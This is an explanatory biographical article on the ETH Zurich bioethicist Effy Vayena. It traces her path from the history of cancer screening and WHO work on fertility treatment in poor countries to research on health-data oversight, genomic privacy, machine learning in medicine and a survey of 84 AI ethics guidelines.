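# Effy Vayena: career, work and public views of the ETH Zurich bioethicist

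## How did a historian of medicine come to work on ethics at the World Health Organization?

Eftychia (Effy) Vayena is a Greek and Swiss bioethicist at ETH Zurich (the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich), a public university for science and engineering. She has been Full Professor of Bioethics there since 2017 and a vice president since January 2026. Both dates come from the ETH Board, which governs the Swiss federal institutes of technology and announced her appointment as vice president in *Effy Vayena to join the Executive Board of ETH Zurich* (2025).

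Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences. Vayena summarised its methods in *Ethical issues in assisted reproduction* (2004), an outline for a training course in Geneva, where she listed duty-based, utilitarian and feminist analysis. Roughly, a duty-based argument depends on what people owe one another whatever the consequences, a utilitarian one on the balance of good and bad results for everyone, and a feminist one on how a practice treats women. She added the principles of respect for persons, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

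A set of her training slides, on the website of GFMER, a Geneva foundation for medical education, applies these principles to a case. A woman of 30 and her partner both carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, so any child of theirs has a one in four chance of the disease. Although she is not infertile, she asks a British public hospital for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, so that the clinic can test the embryos and implant only those without the gene. Respect for persons favours letting the couple choose. Non-maleficence concerns the medical risks of IVF for a woman who could conceive without it, and justice concerns the hospital's budget. Vayena also asks in the slides who should judge the welfare of the future child: the parents, the medical staff, or society and the law. Later, in 2016, she voted as a new Swiss citizen for a revision of Swiss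 law to allow embryo testing, as she told the journalist Celia Luterbacher.

### A historian's training

Vayena grew up on the Greek island of Lefkada and took her first degree in history at the University of Athens. She then went to Imperial College London for a master's in the history of science, technology and medicine. There she researched the effects of IVF, then a new technique, and the ethical questions it raised. She went on to earn a doctorate at the University of Minnesota under the historian of medicine John Eyler.

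Published profiles differ on the field of this doctorate. Luterbacher (2017), in *Experimenting with ideas*, gives it as the social history of medicine and bioethics. Fisch (2024), in *Switzerland has a vibrant scientific research industry and a culture of innovation*, gives it as the history of science in one place and the history of medicine in another. If Luterbacher is right, Vayena had some formal grounding in ethics before she went to Geneva, and her change of field was less abrupt than her thesis topic suggests.

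That thesis, *Cancer detectors* (1999), followed the Pap test and screening for cervical cancer across several countries from 1928 to 1970. In a Pap test, a doctor takes cells from the cervix and a laboratory examines them under a microscope for changes that signal cancer. The test is named after George Papanicolaou, a Greek immigrant to the United States, who presented his discovery in 1928 at a eugenics conference in Battle Creek, Michigan. Few listeners were impressed, according to the history magazine Distillations. Doctors only took notice a decade later. Papanicolaou and the gynaecologist Herbert Traut then tested more than 3,000 women and found 127 cases of cervical cancer, nearly all of them early.

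The period Vayena chose therefore begins with a failed presentation and covers the decades in which the smear became routine. In *Cancer, women and public health*, the historian Ilana Löwy describes smear testing as the first attempt at mass screening for a human cancer and the model for later screening of the breast, colon and prostate. She also disputes the usual view that it was an unproblematic success. The subject was useful for someone heading towards ethics, because screening tests people who feel well, and a health service has to decide whom to invite and how much to spend on them.

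In 1997 and 1998, while still working on her thesis, Vayena was a research assistant in the History Office of the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. The dates come from her curriculum vitae, *Dr. Effy Vayena*, published by the European Forum Alpbach, a conference in Austria.

Vayena told Luterbacher that she had started with history and the history of ideas but became "more interested in the controversies I encountered in ethics and medicine", especially over assisted reproduction and genetics. She was recalling this many years later, but her master's project on IVF fits the account well. She gave Fisch a more practical explanation. She was looking for a postdoctoral position and found a relevant research programme at the World Health Organization (WHO). She moved to Geneva for what was meant to be one year and stayed for seven.

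### Technical officer in Geneva

Vayena worked at WHO, the United Nations' health agency, from 2000 to 2007 as a technical officer in the department for reproductive health. According to European Forum Alpbach, she was in the department's Family Planning Group until 2003 and then in its Director's Office. She later advised WHO on artificial intelligence.

Vayena's job included travelling to research groups to help them set up ethical research programmes and practices. In most places, this means making sure that volunteers understand a study and agree to it, and that someone independent has reviewed the plan. Myanmar made a particular impression on her. She told Luterbacher that the researchers there spoke candidly about their lack of funding, the ethical norms they valued and human rights. They also built their own cars to get around, and she rode in one. This is only her own account, and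 it includes little about what the visits achieved, but it shows that she encountered research ethics early on as a practical matter, among people with very little money.

Her main published work from these years came out of a 1999 request from the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states decide its policy. The Assembly asked WHO to review assisted reproduction and its social and ethical implications. Assisted reproduction here means treatments, such as IVF, that handle eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body. Vayena's department brought together more than 40 people from 22 countries in Geneva from 17 to 21 September 2001. WHO had held a similar meeting in 1990, but with the emphasis on technique. The 2001 participants included clinicians, embryologists, social scientists, ethicists and patient representatives, and all could attend every session.

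Vayena edited the proceedings with two colleagues from the department, the medical officer Patrick Rowe and the scientist David Griffin, as *Current Practices and Controversies in Assisted Reproduction* (2002). Other people wrote the chapters, and WHO held them responsible for the opinions they expressed, so the arguments below are not necessarily Vayena's. She signed the foreword with Rowe, Griffin and two others. They wrote that infertility affected more than 80 million people, most of them in developing countries, where treatment was largely unavailable.

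### Fertility treatment on a small health budget

Infertility in poor countries often results from infections that are sexually transmitted or follow childbirth or an unsafe abortion. Blocked fallopian tubes account for up to two-thirds of infertility among childless women in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the foreword. IVF bypasses the tubes, so the places that most need it are often the least able to pay for it. Vayena spent much of her time at WHO on whether such an expensive treatment belongs in their health systems.

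There is a serious case against spending money on infertility treatment. Infertility by itself does not kill, unlike malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Mahmoud Fathalla, an Egyptian physician who wrote the opening chapter of the 2002 report, pointed out that money spent on one condition is unavailable for another. He noted that infertility was not among the 96 causes the World Bank listed when it ranked the burden of disease among women by years of healthy life lost. Prevention also looks like better value, since treating an infection early may save a woman's fertility for a fraction of the price of IVF. Other critics add that a country with a fast-growing population should not pay for more births.

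The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from Osato Giwa-Osagie, a Lagos gynaecologist who wanted more treatment to be available. He surveyed clinics in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa for the same volume. One cycle of IVF in Nigeria cost about $2,000 to $2,700, or around three or four years' pay at the minimum wage of $52 to $60 a month. Nigeria had at least 12 million infertile people and fewer than 600 IVF cycles a year. Giwa-Osagie's team had achieved pregnancies at a public teaching hospital in the 1980s, but the service received no public money and moved to the private sector.

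Most attempts also failed. He could only guess that between 5% and 15% ended with a baby to take home, because some clinics would not share their results. At his prices, that works out to between $13,000 and $54,000 for each baby. A health ministry with an unfinished vaccination programme could not ignore that cost, even if the estimate is only roughly right.

Abdallah Daar and Zara Merali, then writing from Toronto and New Jersey, made the opposite case in their chapter, starting with what happens to people who remain childless. They proposed a scale of six levels, which runs from guilt and self-blame, through marital and economic stress, to violence, loss of social standing and finally death by suicide, starvation or disease. They argued that the consequences rarely go past the second level in rich countries but are seldom as mild as the third in Asia and Africa. They cited a study in Andhra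 Pradesh, India, where about 70% of infertile women faced physical violence for their "failure" and nearly 20% reported severe violence by their husbands. The scale is a proposal, not a measurement, and Daar and Merali admit that data from Latin America were thin, but their chapter is still a strong argument against treating infertility as a minor complaint.

Daar and Merali answer the overpopulation argument well. Every treatment that saves a life also adds to the population, and nobody withholds antibiotics for that reason. It is also unclear why infertile couples in particular should adopt, when fertile couples could have one fewer child and adopt instead. Their answer drew on the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who held that educating women is a fairer and far more effective way to slow population growth. In *Reproductive Technologies in Developing Countries* (1995), Macklin had examined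 the overpopulation and limited-resources arguments, along with the danger of poorly trained practitioners, and concluded that the ethical problems were real but not unique to developing countries. She also sat on the planning committee for the 2001 meeting.

Daar and Merali are less convincing on money. They replied that governments which claim to lack money have often mismanaged their budgets, a point they took from the economist Amartya Sen, and that public-private partnerships could lower prices. Both things may be true, but a wasteful ministry still has to choose what to fund first. The severity of the suffering does not settle that choice either, because much of the harm on their scale comes from husbands, in-laws and neighbours, and a treatment that fails most of the time leaves most women in the same position. Their reply to the argument for prevention alone does hold up. They point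 out, as Fathalla does, that prevention does nothing for couples who are already infertile and that some infertility cannot be prevented.

Access to treatment also raises a question of fairness. Florencia Luna, an Argentine philosopher, pointed out in her chapter on Latin America that infections and unsafe abortions put poor women at greater risk of infertility, while treatment is offered in private clinics for the better off. She wrote that people excuse this with the prejudice that poor women have plenty of children anyway.

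The participants agreed to recommend that infertility be treated as a public health issue everywhere, and that researchers look for cheap procedures that are also safe and effective. Where public funds fell short, they suggested other sources of money, and networks of local clinics that would screen couples and refer only suitable ones to a specialist centre. They also wanted the public to know more about the causes of infertility, so that fewer people would need treatment. They did not tell poor countries to pay for IVF, and someone could accept all their recommendations while thinking that a given country should not yet do so.

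Vayena returned to the subject under her own name after leaving WHO. In a four-page article, *Assisted reproductive technologies in developing countries: are we caring yet?*, Vayena, Peterson and colleagues (2009) saw a shift in attitudes. People were now trying out low-cost IVF for places with limited resources, and the four co-authors called this a positive and needed development. But they said planners should start from each country's own infertility needs and consider where infertility services fit within wider reproductive health programmes. Here they conceded a fair amount to supporters of prevention, since such programmes can also treat the infections that cause so much infertility. They also wanted equitable access, without which cheaper IVF could remain a treatment for the urban middle class.

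Their remaining condition was surveillance, meaning registers that record treatments and their outcomes. One of the four, the Swedish physician Karl Nygren, had written two chapters on such registers for the 2002 report. In the same volume, Giwa-Osagie suggested that African clinics might raise their low success rates by transferring up to four embryos at a time. The meeting as a whole recommended no more than two, because twins and triplets are far more often premature and neonatal care is expensive. A clinic that transfers four embryos can advertise a better pregnancy rate at the same price per cycle, while families or a public hospital pay for the premature babies' care. Without a register, a health ministry would have trouble telling whether its low-cost IVF was still cheap once that care was counted.

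## What did she work on at the University of Zurich, and how did her lab begin?

Vayena left WHO in 2007 for the University of Zurich, where she worked for the next ten years. She arrived with a background in fertility treatment. When she left, the ETH Board described her as an expert on the ethics of digital health care, with a particular interest in the personal data that smartphone sensors collect (*18 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2017).

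Accounts of when Vayena returned to academia differ by a year. Luterbacher writes that Vayena decided in 2008 to return through a habilitation programme at Zurich, but the curriculum vitae published by European Forum Alpbach lists her as a senior researcher at the university's Institute of Biomedical Ethics from 2007. HDR UK, a British institute for health data research, also gives 2007. The curriculum vitae is more reliable because it lists her posts year by year, with no gap after WHO. Both years could be right if she took the job in 2007 and started the habilitation in 2008.

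At the institute she coordinated the PhD programme in biomedical ethics and law, which she had helped set up. She also worked on her habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate that German-speaking universities traditionally require for a professorship. Candidates have to show successful independent research and teaching experience, as the University of Bern explains in *Habilitation (i.e. qualification to teach at a university)*. Those who succeed at Zurich become privatdozents, who are authorised to teach, according to the University of Zurich's *Habilitations*. The qualification does not come with a professorship. Vayena completed hers, in bioethics and health policy, shortly before 2015. Her doctoral thesis had been on the history of cancer screening, so the habilitation gave her formal standing in the field she had worked in since Geneva.

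### From embryos to genomes

Vayena moved gradually from reproduction to data, two areas connected by genetics. A couple who ask a clinic to test their embryos for cystic fibrosis, for example, have to decide what to do with genetic information. By September 2011 she was discussing similar questions about the genes of patients in general at a Swiss conference on personalised medicine, which fits prevention and treatment to a person's genes and other individual data. Fügi (2011), who blogged from the conference, reported that Vayena warned of genetic discrimination, false reassurance and misplaced anxiety. Vayena also raised a concern familiar from her WHO years, that only 10% of the world's health research spending goes to problems that mainly affect the poorest 90% of people.

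She asked the same audience whether taking part in research is a social responsibility, or even a moral duty. This question hardly arises in a fertility clinic, where the decision mostly concerns a couple and their possible child. But researchers learn little from one genome and need to compare many people's genomes and link them to medical records, so a patient who keeps her data to herself may be withholding something useful to others. This leads to the question of who may hold the data and on what terms.

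In citizen science, members of the public collect data or run studies themselves, and smartphones and social media had made this much easier. In *Adapting Standards*, Vayena and Tasioulas (2013) examined health studies that groups of participants had started and run. Some of the results had already appeared in leading biomedical journals. But a group that forms online may have no link to a university or hospital, and therefore no obvious ethics committee to review its plans.

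Vayena and her co-author, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas, then at University College London (UCL), compared such projects with standard research. They listed several differences, including weaker ties to institutions, different incentives and a tendency to self-experiment. They concluded that ethical oversight was needed but had to be adapted to this kind of research. That seems right. Ethics review exists largely to protect volunteers from researchers, and someone who tries a diet or a supplement on himself is both. But a large online group will also include people who simply follow the organisers' instructions, and they can be misled or harmed much like any other volunteers. From 2014 to 2016 Vayena was also an honorary senior research associate at UCL's Faculty of Laws.

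### The professorship and the lab

In February 2015 the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which funds research at Swiss universities, awarded 40 SNSF professorships, and Vayena received one of the eleven that went to Zurich. The foundation paid for these fixed-term assistant professorships, and Swiss universities hosted them. The average award that year was 1.46 million Swiss francs over four years, enough to hire a team, according to the SNSF (2015). Most former holders (83%) had gone on to permanent professorships, and Vayena did so after about two years, when ETH Zurich appointed her.

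Vayena was Assistant Professor of Health Policy at the university's Epidemiology, Biostatistics and Prevention Institute. The SNSF's official list of awards, *SNF-Förderungsprofessuren* (2015), gives her project as "Ethics and Society in Personalised Medicine". The University of Zurich's *Personalized Medicine* names four people who worked on it with her, including Alessandro Blasimme, who later wrote with her on the oversight of health data and on AI. The team combined empirical research with normative analysis (argument about what people ought to do) and aimed to produce recommendations policymakers could use.

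Vayena founded the Health Ethics and Policy Lab at the University of Zurich in 2015, according to GESDA's *Effy Vayena*, and took it with her to ETH Zurich in 2017. The lab started with questions about genomes and large collections of health data. Sequencing can reveal much about a patient's likely future, and Vayena asked how much of this doctors should tell the patient, whether anyone else should know, and whether the information should stay private or be used for the greater good. The lab has no laboratory equipment, and she told Luterbacher, "I like to think of it more as experimenting with ideas."

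She still discussed the ethics of reproduction while she was an SNSF professor. The University of Zurich reported that the newspaper NZZ interviewed her about the ethics of using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on human embryos.

### Looking for outbreaks in social media posts

Health authorities traditionally learn of an outbreak from doctors and laboratories. In digital disease detection, researchers look for signs of it in web searches, social media posts and other data that people produce online, often without any thought of public health. This can be faster. In 2014, reports of Ebola in West Africa appeared on digital channels before the official reports.

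Vayena, Marcel Salathé, Lawrence Madoff and John Brownstein gave this example in *Ethical Challenges of Big Data in Public Health* (2015) and then set out what could go wrong. Vayena's three co-authors all worked on digital surveillance, so the article is sympathetic to the method. The four wanted ethics to be part of its development from the start. They sorted the problems into three groups: the context in which people use the data, the quality of the method, and the legitimacy of digital surveillance as a whole.

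To illustrate the three, suppose a health agency's program counts posts from a seaside resort that mention fever or a cough. The count is usually about 200 a week. One week it rises to 600, and the agency announces a possible flu outbreak.

The first thing to check is the method, since healthy people may have started discussing flu after a television report. Something similar may have happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches and put them too high for the United States in 2013. Critics suggested that media coverage had prompted extra searches, or that people were using search terms differently from when Google built the algorithm. A false alarm at the resort would lead tourists to cancel their bookings, hotels to lose money and other people to avoid the residents. Vayena and colleagues therefore held that testing and recalibrating the algorithm is an ethical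 requirement as well as a scientific one. This is the most convincing part of the article, because even a completely anonymous count could ruin the resort's season.

Context matters because a drug company could use the same 600 posts to sell cough syrup. The four argued that some practices, such as profiling users or passing data to third parties, might be unacceptable in a company seeking profit but permissible for public health, which benefits everyone. They added that companies might even have a duty to hand over their data for this purpose. A good purpose justifies more than a bad one, but the argument holds only if the agency sticks to its purpose. A government that holds profiles of sick people has powers an advertiser lacks, such as restricting their movements. The four mentioned the danger of wrongly identifying someone as a carrier, and acknowledged that many users may not understand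 who can read their posts or what others can do with them.

Legitimacy concerns what the agency owes people after it raises a false alarm. Existing rules were of limited help because they distinguish between public health practice and research, and digital surveillance can be either. Vayena and colleagues proposed that the field adopt its own standards of good practice and set up monitoring boards. The boards would weigh risks against benefits and could negotiate compensation, for example for a farmer who reports bird flu and may lose his flock as a result. Under the same principle, the hotel owners would also have a claim. The four did not explain who would pay, and boards set up by the field might be slow to rule against it.

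They also declined to insist on each person's consent. This is reasonable for surveillance, because an agency could hardly contact everyone who mentions a cough, and counting only those who agreed might make the figures misleading. Philip Bourne, of the US National Institutes of Health, welcomed the article in a commentary published the same day, *Confronting the Ethical Challenges of Big Data in Public Health* (2015). He agreed that such data had huge appeal and equally large risks.

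### Who controls a genome?

Consent is harder to do without for genomes, which are among the most identifiable data a person has. Vayena worked on this problem with Urs Gasser, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, where she was a fellow in 2015–16. She then became a faculty associate of the centre, which had been renamed Berkman Klein, and in 2016–17 she was also visiting faculty at the Harvard Center for Bioethics.

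Scientists want genomic data to be open because discoveries depend on linking genomes to other information about the same people. In *Between Openness and Privacy in Genomics*, Vayena and Gasser (2016) doubted that removing names would be enough to reconcile this openness with privacy. Researchers had already identified people in supposedly anonymous genomic data, and personalised medicine often requires knowing whose genome it is. They thought encryption and similar tools would help but could not settle what privacy requires.

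Vayena and Gasser argued that the right to privacy gives people reasonable, but not absolute, control over their information. Some uses of that information in the public interest, including some genomic research, therefore do not infringe the right. They considered it too crude to assume, as many people do, that privacy and medical research are opposed and that research must sometimes override patients' rights for the greater good.

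Much then depends on what is reasonable. Vayena and Gasser wrote that this is partly a matter of practical circumstances and partly of moral norms such as transparency, reciprocity and the common good. But if the common good helps determine how far the right extends, a researcher with a worthwhile project can tell an unwilling patient that she has lost nothing, which would be false under the cruder view.

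Their writing on consent offers her some protection. They considered individual control necessary but insufficient, and pointed to care.data, a British plan to make national medical data available for research. The plan stopped in 2014 amid public suspicion, and they took this as evidence that meeting the legal requirements does not earn trust. Consent is also limited because a person's genome reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share anything, and because nobody can foresee every future use of the data.

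Some writers favoured "open consent", in which researchers tell volunteers that they cannot promise privacy. Vayena and Gasser replied that disclosing a risk does not show that it is justified. Someone who freely shares her genome keeps her right to privacy, and whoever uses the data still has to protect it. The point is sound and applies well beyond genetics, because otherwise an institution could escape its responsibilities by disclosing the risks in a consent form.

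They also wanted people to have a continuing say in what happens to their data. They were excited by one proposal, a data cooperative that citizens would own and run independently of governments and companies. Members would authorise the use of their pooled data, vote on its general uses and share in the benefits. Vayena's project at Harvard was also about cooperatives. In an interview for Lee and Nelson's *Welcome New Fellows* (2015), she called the aim "augmented participation", meaning both more participants and a larger role for them in decisions.

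A cooperative partly solves the problem of what is reasonable, since its members can decide together. It would not help relatives who had not joined, and members who lose a vote might still object. Vayena and Gasser conceded that there was little evidence of how any such scheme would work in practice. At a conference that Vayena's lab held in Zurich in 2016, the biologist Ernst Hafen presented Midata, a Swiss cooperative in which citizens deposit their health data in something like a bank account and choose who has access. Ritter reported in *Medicine at a Turning Point* that Midata was running pilot projects and reinvested any proceeds in research.

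### Making rules by deliberation

Vayena's interest in participation extends to how societies set ethical rules. She told Luterbacher that they should ideally create norms "through reflection, democratic participation and deliberation", and that Switzerland's direct democracy made it an interesting place to study how this happens. She had just voted in favour of embryo testing in the referendum of 5 June 2016, as did the majority.

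In her training slides she had asked whether parents, doctors or society should judge the welfare of a future child. The referendum gave society a limited say, because voters could only accept or reject a text that others had written. Members of a data cooperative would have a more continuous role. But unlike a referendum, which is open to every citizen, a cooperative consults only its members, who may well be unusually keen on sharing data.

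Speakers at the 2016 conference also discussed artificial intelligence, which became her next subject. Salathé described a study in which an algorithm recognised skin cancer in 60% of cases and dermatologists in 46%, and he predicted thousands more studies like it. The following March, Vayena told Luterbacher, who was profiling her, that in the long term she would like to study how artificial intelligence affects medical research and health care.

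## What have she and her colleagues at ETH Zurich contributed to the ethics of AI?

The ETH Board appointed Vayena Full Professor of Bioethics on 17 May 2017. It wanted to emphasize health ethics, particularly for the medical students ETH Zurich would be training, and to link the subject with big data, one of the university's strategic priorities. The Board did not mention artificial intelligence (AI) in its reasons, but Vayena already worked on the kind of health data that machine learning uses in medicine. In machine learning, now the most common form of AI, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote.

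Alessandro Blasimme, who had worked with her at the University of Zurich, moved to ETH Zurich as a senior researcher in the same year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Alessandro Blasimme*. He has a doctorate in bioethics from Milan and previously held a research post at INSERM, the French medical research institute. He is still at the lab as a senior scientist and lecturer, and SNF Nostos' *Alessandro Blasimme* lists him as a contributor to a 2026 exhibition by ETH Zurich.

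### What a single ethics review misses

In *Health Research with Big Data* (2018), Vayena and Blasimme argued that a single ethics review before a study starts cannot cover research that reuses and combines data for years. They proposed systemic oversight, in which several bodies supervise health data research continuously.

In *Systemic Oversight*, a post on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Blasimme and Vayena asked readers to imagine a trial of a diet's effect on ageing, with thousands of participants enrolled for many years. A committee can judge the diet at the outset, but it can hardly judge in advance a proposal made eight years later to link the participants' records to their supermarket loyalty cards, or to analyse those records with an algorithm that did not exist when the participants signed up.

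Consent does not fill this gap. Nobody can foresee every future use of the data, as Vayena and Gasser had already argued. American and European rules generally let researchers reuse samples without asking again once they have removed the names. People whose data come from phones and websites often never receive a research consent form, and hardly anyone reads privacy notices. Vayena and Blasimme feared that insisting on consent in these conditions would give people an illusion of control, though they still wanted consent to offer more specific choices.

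They also thought reviewers could not foresee in a single review how big data research might affect people who took no part in it. If the diet trial linked rapid ageing to a particular ethnic group, for example, insurers might treat everyone in that group differently.

Vayena and Blasimme listed six features that oversight should have. It should be adaptive, with new safeguards for new kinds of data, and flexible, so that protection depends on how researchers use data and not on where it came from. In the diet trial, a shopping record that helps predict disease would get the same care as a medical record. Oversight should also include monitoring for new risks after the study has started, and responsiveness, which means containing any harm and compensating people for it. Finally, it should be reflexive, with overseers considering how their categories affect the people in them, and inclusive,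 with patients and marginalised groups involved early.

The rule about use is the most practical of these, because a shopping record can reveal an illness as surely as a prescription can. The rest is vaguer, and Vayena and Blasimme wrote that their proposal would have "numerous procedural implications, which we do not discuss here". They did not say who would oversee the diet trial in its eighth year, who would pay, or who could stop it. They also admitted that spreading responsibility over many bodies makes it harder to tell who made a decision. Their remedy was to keep the process open to changes from the people concerned, but that is little use to a volunteer who has already been harmed and needs to know where to complain.

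In the article's disclosure note, Vayena stated that she favoured both greater access to health data and better governance of it. Systemic oversight fits both aims, since researchers could start with broad permission and accept supervision later. A person who distrusts the supervisors would still prefer to be asked for consent each time.

Vayena's lab then studied ethics committees. In *Considerations for ethics review of big data health research*, Ienca, Ferretti and colleagues (2018) searched five databases, found 1,093 publications and analysed 263 of them to map the difficulties that big data causes for ethics review. In *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020) wrote that it was unclear whether review boards should be responsible for big data research at all. Vayena co-authored both papers, as well as *Ethics review of big data research*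 (2021), in which sixteen authors, including a member of Zurich's cantonal ethics committee, considered which parts of the review system to keep.

Researchers elsewhere have used the systemic oversight proposal mainly as a framework for analysis. *Governing partnerships with technology companies as part of the COVID-19 response* applied it to Canadian health organisations that worked with private firms. In Singapore, people discussing the use of health data for precision medicine asked who oversees the overseers, and *Who is watching the watchdog?* suggested systemic oversight as one possible answer. It is only a partial answer, because any additional overseers also need oversight.

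### Machine learning in the clinic

Vayena and Blasimme turned from research data to the products that companies make with them in *Machine learning in medicine* (2018), written with the Harvard Law School professor I. Glenn Cohen. They imagined a device that examines microscope images of tumours and predicts the tumours' genetic mutations. A hospital without genetic testing could use it to choose a cancer drug, but its doctors would not know which features of the image had led to the prediction, or why those features should be related to the mutations.

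The first problems arise with the data, because the developer needs many images from many hospitals, and patients will have given different permissions under different laws. The European Union's data protection regulation covers its residents' data wherever a company processes it. The main American health privacy law covers patient records but not data such as the readings from a phone app that monitors blood glucose. A developer who combines such sources has to work out what is allowed for each.

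Vayena and colleagues also addressed fairness, distinguishing two kinds of bias in medical data. Sometimes the records are wrong. American doctors, for example, have long overdiagnosed schizophrenia in African Americans. In other cases a group is missing, so an algorithm trained mostly on older white men makes poor predictions for younger black women. They praised All of Us, an American programme that is building a more representative collection of health data. That should help with missing groups, but it would do much less about the schizophrenia diagnoses, since more records from the same clinics would repeat the mistake. Vayena and her colleagues also wanted regulators to set standards for recognising bias, and ethics committees to check that developers met them.

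Algorithms that keep learning also pose a problem for regulators, who cannot run a clinical trial for every update. The three proposed that regulators monitor such products after approval and that developers document how the software changes. This closely resembles systemic oversight but is easier to put into practice, because medicines and devices regulators already exist and can take products off the market.

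Their demands on clinical use are more debatable. They held that doctors must understand at least the basic workings of a device to inform their patients, and that developers must therefore explain the general logic behind its decisions. Yet doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works, because trials have shown that it is effective. If the tumour device had passed equally good trials, refusing to use it because its decisions were unexplained could deprive some patients of a useful treatment. An explanation would still help a doctor notice when the device was going wrong, for example because a new laboratory stained its slides differently.

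They also foresaw that an insurer might refuse to pay for a treatment the algorithm recommended against. The algorithm's output could then determine the treatment, however long the doctor and patient discussed the options. This danger exists whether or not anyone can explain the algorithm.

### Eighty-four documents

By 2018 companies, governments and professional bodies were publishing AI ethics guidelines, non-binding documents that set out principles for developing and using AI. Vayena wrote one, the AI4People framework, with twelve others. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) combined six earlier sets of principles into five, the four usual principles of bioethics plus "explicability", and made 20 policy recommendations.

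The following year Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI ethics guidelines agreed with one another. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in September 2019 as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. The first author, Anna Jobin, is a sociologist who worked at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2020, according to her curriculum vitae, Jobin (2026). She has been an assistant professor at the University of Fribourg since July 2025. She is also president of the Swiss Federal Media Commission, which advises the government, according to the University of Fribourg's *Anna Jobin*.

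Marcello Ienca joined Vayena's lab after a doctorate in biomedical ethics at Basel. He is known for his work on neurorights, which are proposed rights over one's own brain and mental life. He and Vayena also wrote about the ethics of research with hacked data. The Technical University of Munich appointed him professor of the ethics of AI and neuroscience in 2023, according to its page *Prof. Dr. Marcello Ienca*.

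No database of AI guidelines existed, so the three searched in several ways. They found 27 documents through four web pages that collected links to guidelines. They then ran six Google searches in a private browser window and checked the first 200 results of each, which added 28. They found 17 more by following references from one document to another, and added 12 recent ones up to 23 April 2019. Of the 84 documents, 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18.

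One researcher then read the documents and tagged every relevant passage, using 3,457 tags, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these 1,180 tags into eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms included |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, absence of bias, redress |
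| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

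No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues saw convergence on the first five, each of which appeared in more than half. That cutoff is slightly arbitrary, since beneficence would have passed it with two more documents. The broad categories also make agreement look greater than it was. For example, a company's promise to disclose how it uses data and a campaign group's call for companies to publish their source code both count towards transparency.

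The three made this point themselves, and their account of the disagreements is more informative than the totals. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to recommend audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The documents differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the industry should be responsible for what AI does, and on whether AI itself should be accountable in the way a person is. Companies tended to write about benefits to customers, while other issuers wrote about benefits to humanity or "all sentient creatures". Many documents sought to increase public trust in AI, but one warned against trusting it too much.

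Some of the principles also conflict in practice, so a company could endorse all five and still not know what to do. The developer of the tumour device needs images from a large and varied group of patients to make it fair, but has to let those patients refuse to respect their privacy and autonomy. If refusals are more common in one ethnic group, the device may work less well for that group.

### Who was missing?

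American and British organisations had issued 34 of the 84 documents. EU institutions and the other member states accounted for 19, and Japan for four. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. "How would you call it global if not everyone is involved?" Jobin asked in an interview for Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019). She worried that regions without their own principles would have little influence once regulations and treaties followed. She suggested learning from Montreal, where the university had consulted the public at length about its declaration on AI.

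Her concern was reasonable, but the method explains part of the gap. The three included only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded anything that Chilean, Brazilian or Chinese ministries published only in their own languages. The result for Africa is more secure, because many African governments publish in English or French. Jobin and colleagues acknowledged that their search might favour English documents.

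In a larger review, *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) analysed 116 documents for a committee of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. They added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered and left out intergovernmental bodies. The same five principles were again the most common, and organisations from the global south were still scarce. However, this is not independent confirmation, because Ienca and Vayena used the 2019 collection as one of their starting points and sorted the new documents into categories they had already developed with Jobin.

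One new finding was that only slightly more than half of the documents explicitly recommended promoting human rights or warned against violating them. Documents from the Council of Europe's member countries put more emphasis on solidarity and trust, and less on beneficence and dignity, than those from elsewhere.

### Principles without enforcement

The main objection to all these guidelines is that an organisation can publish them and change nothing. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch classes Deutsche Telekom's as a "voluntary commitment" in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. In medicine, institutions enforce similar principles. An ethics committee can refuse to approve a study, and a doctor who ignores a patient's refusal may be taken to court or lose the right to practise. An engineer who ignores an employer's fairness principle faces no comparable consequence unless the law also forbids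 the act.

Jobin and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They cited critics who suspected companies of using ethics to avoid regulation. They pointed out that the guidelines left it unclear which principles should take priority, how to settle conflicts between them and who should enforce them. They added that ethics review boards would not usually cover AI in companies or governments unless someone extended their powers. They called for a shift from writing principles to applying them.

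Vayena and her colleagues could not show how wide the gap between principles and practice was, because they studied documents and did not examine whether companies such as Google or SAP built anything differently after publishing principles. Their figures are good evidence of what organisations were willing to endorse in spring 2019, but weak evidence of how those organisations behaved. Later work addressed the gap directly. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), for example, lists the 2019 study alongside more practical material such as guidelines for buying AI systems.

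In 2020, Ienca and Vayena took a firmer position, telling the Council of Europe that guidelines can influence decisions but cannot replace binding rules, and that companies with a conflict of interest may promote self-regulation to avoid such rules. They thought the five common principles could give lawmakers a starting point. Because people disagree sharply about what those principles require, Ienca and Vayena wanted open democratic deliberation to settle the details. This fits Vayena's earlier view of how societies should make ethical rules. It is also more convincing than leaving the details to the companies, although parliaments may take years to decide questions that engineers must answer within days.

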